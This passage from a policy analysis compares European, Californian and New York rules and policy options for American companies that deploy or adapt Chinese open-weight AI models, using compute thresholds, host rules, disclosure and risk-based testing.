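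"Addicted" also suggests that Chinese developers could raise prices once customers depend on them. DeepSeek raised its prices steeply in August. But customers could run the same weights on another host, so the strategy would work much better with closed models than with open ones.

A committee report has no legal force, so its recommendations need legislation or action by the administration to take effect. The administration showed signs of acting in July, when CNBC reported that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI, according to Cooper (2026) in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*. No general restriction seems to have followed. The August testing framework did not cover Chinese open models, and the October order did not apply to private users. Companies could still legally use Chinese models in late November, though the committees continued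 to caution against it.

### European and state rules for adapted models

Responsibility for an adapted model under the European Union's AI Act depends partly on how much the adapter changed it. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider, such as documenting the model and summarising the training data, then cover only its own changes. These rules apply to American startups that sell in the EU.

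Harvey would probably stay below the threshold. Its 150 chips, running for two months at 40% of their peak speed, could perform about 10²⁴ operations. The amount of computation Moonshot used to train K3 is unknown, but a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb used earlier. The threshold would be a third of that, 8 × 10²⁴, or about eight times Harvey's estimated total.

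Cursor, unlike Harvey, probably exceeds the threshold. If 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5 was Cursor's own, as reported, Cursor used almost six times as much as the original developer. In Europe it would be the provider of a new model, with duties that Harvey does not have, even though both companies started from Kimi. The test is easy to apply but measures risk crudely, since a small amount of training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

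Moonshot also has duties in Europe. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Smaller open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but the Commission's guidelines don't treat a licence as open source if some commercial users need separate permission, as large hosts of K3 do. Enforcement is difficult because the Commission can fine Moonshot but can't retrieve the weights.

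California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose models exceed it must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law closely.

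Neither law exempts foreign developers, but the threshold may do so in practice. By the same rule of thumb, training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of California's limit, and the larger model in the example would reach only a quarter of it. Chinese laboratories' efficiency helps keep them outside the law, even when their models are nearly as capable as those it covers. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test and has business in America that a state could act against, but a state would find it much harder to collect a penalty from a startup in Beijing.

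Companies that adapt models are even further from the threshold. California's law applies to a developer that itself uses that much computing power, counting later training as well as the original run. Even if Kimi K2.5 took twice as much computing as K2, Composer 2.5 would total about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. So Cursor could be a model provider in the EU but have no duties as a frontier developer in California, where it does much of its business.

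### Where the server is, and what travels with the weights

According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, argues that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server. Basing policy on this view has a practical advantage, because American courts and customers can hold an American host accountable, whoever trained the models it runs. Regulating the host would also let companies keep using cheap models while Washington threatens sanctions and Beijing promises to retaliate.

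Sacks's argument addresses the worry about data going to China, but not the objection that some flaws, such as political bias and weak resistance to hijacking, are in the weights and so remain wherever the model runs.

CAISI found DeepSeek's R1-0528 easy to hijack and GLM-5.2 much more resistant, though both models are Chinese. A rule based on the developer's nationality or on the server that runs the model would treat the two alike, so distinguishing them requires testing.

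### Comparing the options

| Option | What it would cover | Main cost | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban by country of origin | Every risk from the banned models, where companies obey | Higher prices, and possible retaliation | Strong for agencies and large hosts, weak for private copies |
| Rules on hosts and data location | Data leaving the country, and misuse through hosts | Low for companies that already use American hosts | Fairly strong, since there are few large hosts |
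| Disclosure of the base model | No risk directly, but customers can act on the information | Very low | Moderate, since a hidden base model is sometimes discovered |
| Testing according to risk | Hijacking, bias and dangerous abilities | High, and repeated with each new model | Moderate, if buyers or regulators require results |
| Duties on deployers | Harm in actual use, including on a company's own servers | Falls hardest on small companies | Mostly after something has gone wrong |

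A ban could cover the most products, but its reach depends on how it treats adapted models. If it covers only weights published by Chinese companies, it won't apply to Tenet, but if it covers everything developed using those weights, companies will have to trace the origins of software they didn't write. The DeepSeek order already raises this problem, though it targets only one developer. A ban would also strain relations with China, whose commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the DeepSeek order and promised "all necessary measures" in response, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. A ban on private use would affect far more business than a ban on government use.

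Rules on hosts would be easier to enforce, because a few large companies serve many customers. A rule could require them to keep prompts in the United States, watch for misuse and tell customers about serious flaws. It would have to cover routers as well, since a router can pass a request to a host abroad. Such rules would not cover companies that run their own copies, and more companies would run their own if the rules were expensive to follow. The government could then have less oversight than before.

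Disclosure takes little effort, and the other options partly depend on it. A law firm that doesn't know its tool runs on GLM-5.2 can't look up CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. A useful disclosure would give the exact version, because GLM-5.3 was much more capable of cyberattacks than GLM-5.2 despite having the same base. It should also name the company that adapted the model, the host, and any models whose answers were used in training. Cursor has named its base model since May, and naming the base doesn't reveal the training data that makes Composer different, though companies may still object that disclosure reveals trade secrets or frightens customers.

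Testing addresses the flaws that Sacks's approach leaves out, but someone has to pay for it. If a thorough security test cost $200,000, a startup that changed its base model four times a year would spend $800,000 annually, which could easily exceed its savings from using a cheap model. If CAISI or a host tested each model once and shared the results with a thousand customers, each test would cost $200 per customer. Adapted models would still need their own tests, so it makes sense to require these only where failure would be serious, such as in a hospital or an electricity network. American models should face the same requirement there, because attackers can hijack them too.

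Deployers know best how their product is used, but they have some incentive to cut corners, since the startup keeps the savings while its customers bear much of the harm from a leak. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, overstated the problem when he told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" for a lower initial cost. Liability would partly correct the incentive, but it would work badly if a deployer were responsible for a flaw that only the developer or the host could have found. A duty to check therefore needs to come with a right to information from the developer and the host.

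The least burdensome combination would be disclosure for all products, data and monitoring rules for hosts, and tests for high-risk uses regardless of the model's country of origin. Bans are easier to defend for government systems, because the government can inspect what it buys and the public has an interest in secrecy.

None of this would stop a criminal who runs a private copy with the safeguards removed. The last chance to prevent that is before the model's weights are published, and for a Chinese model, the developer and Beijing decide whether to publish. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, but no American rule required this. The two governments have begun to discuss such risks. Washington has proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston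 25 News, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*.
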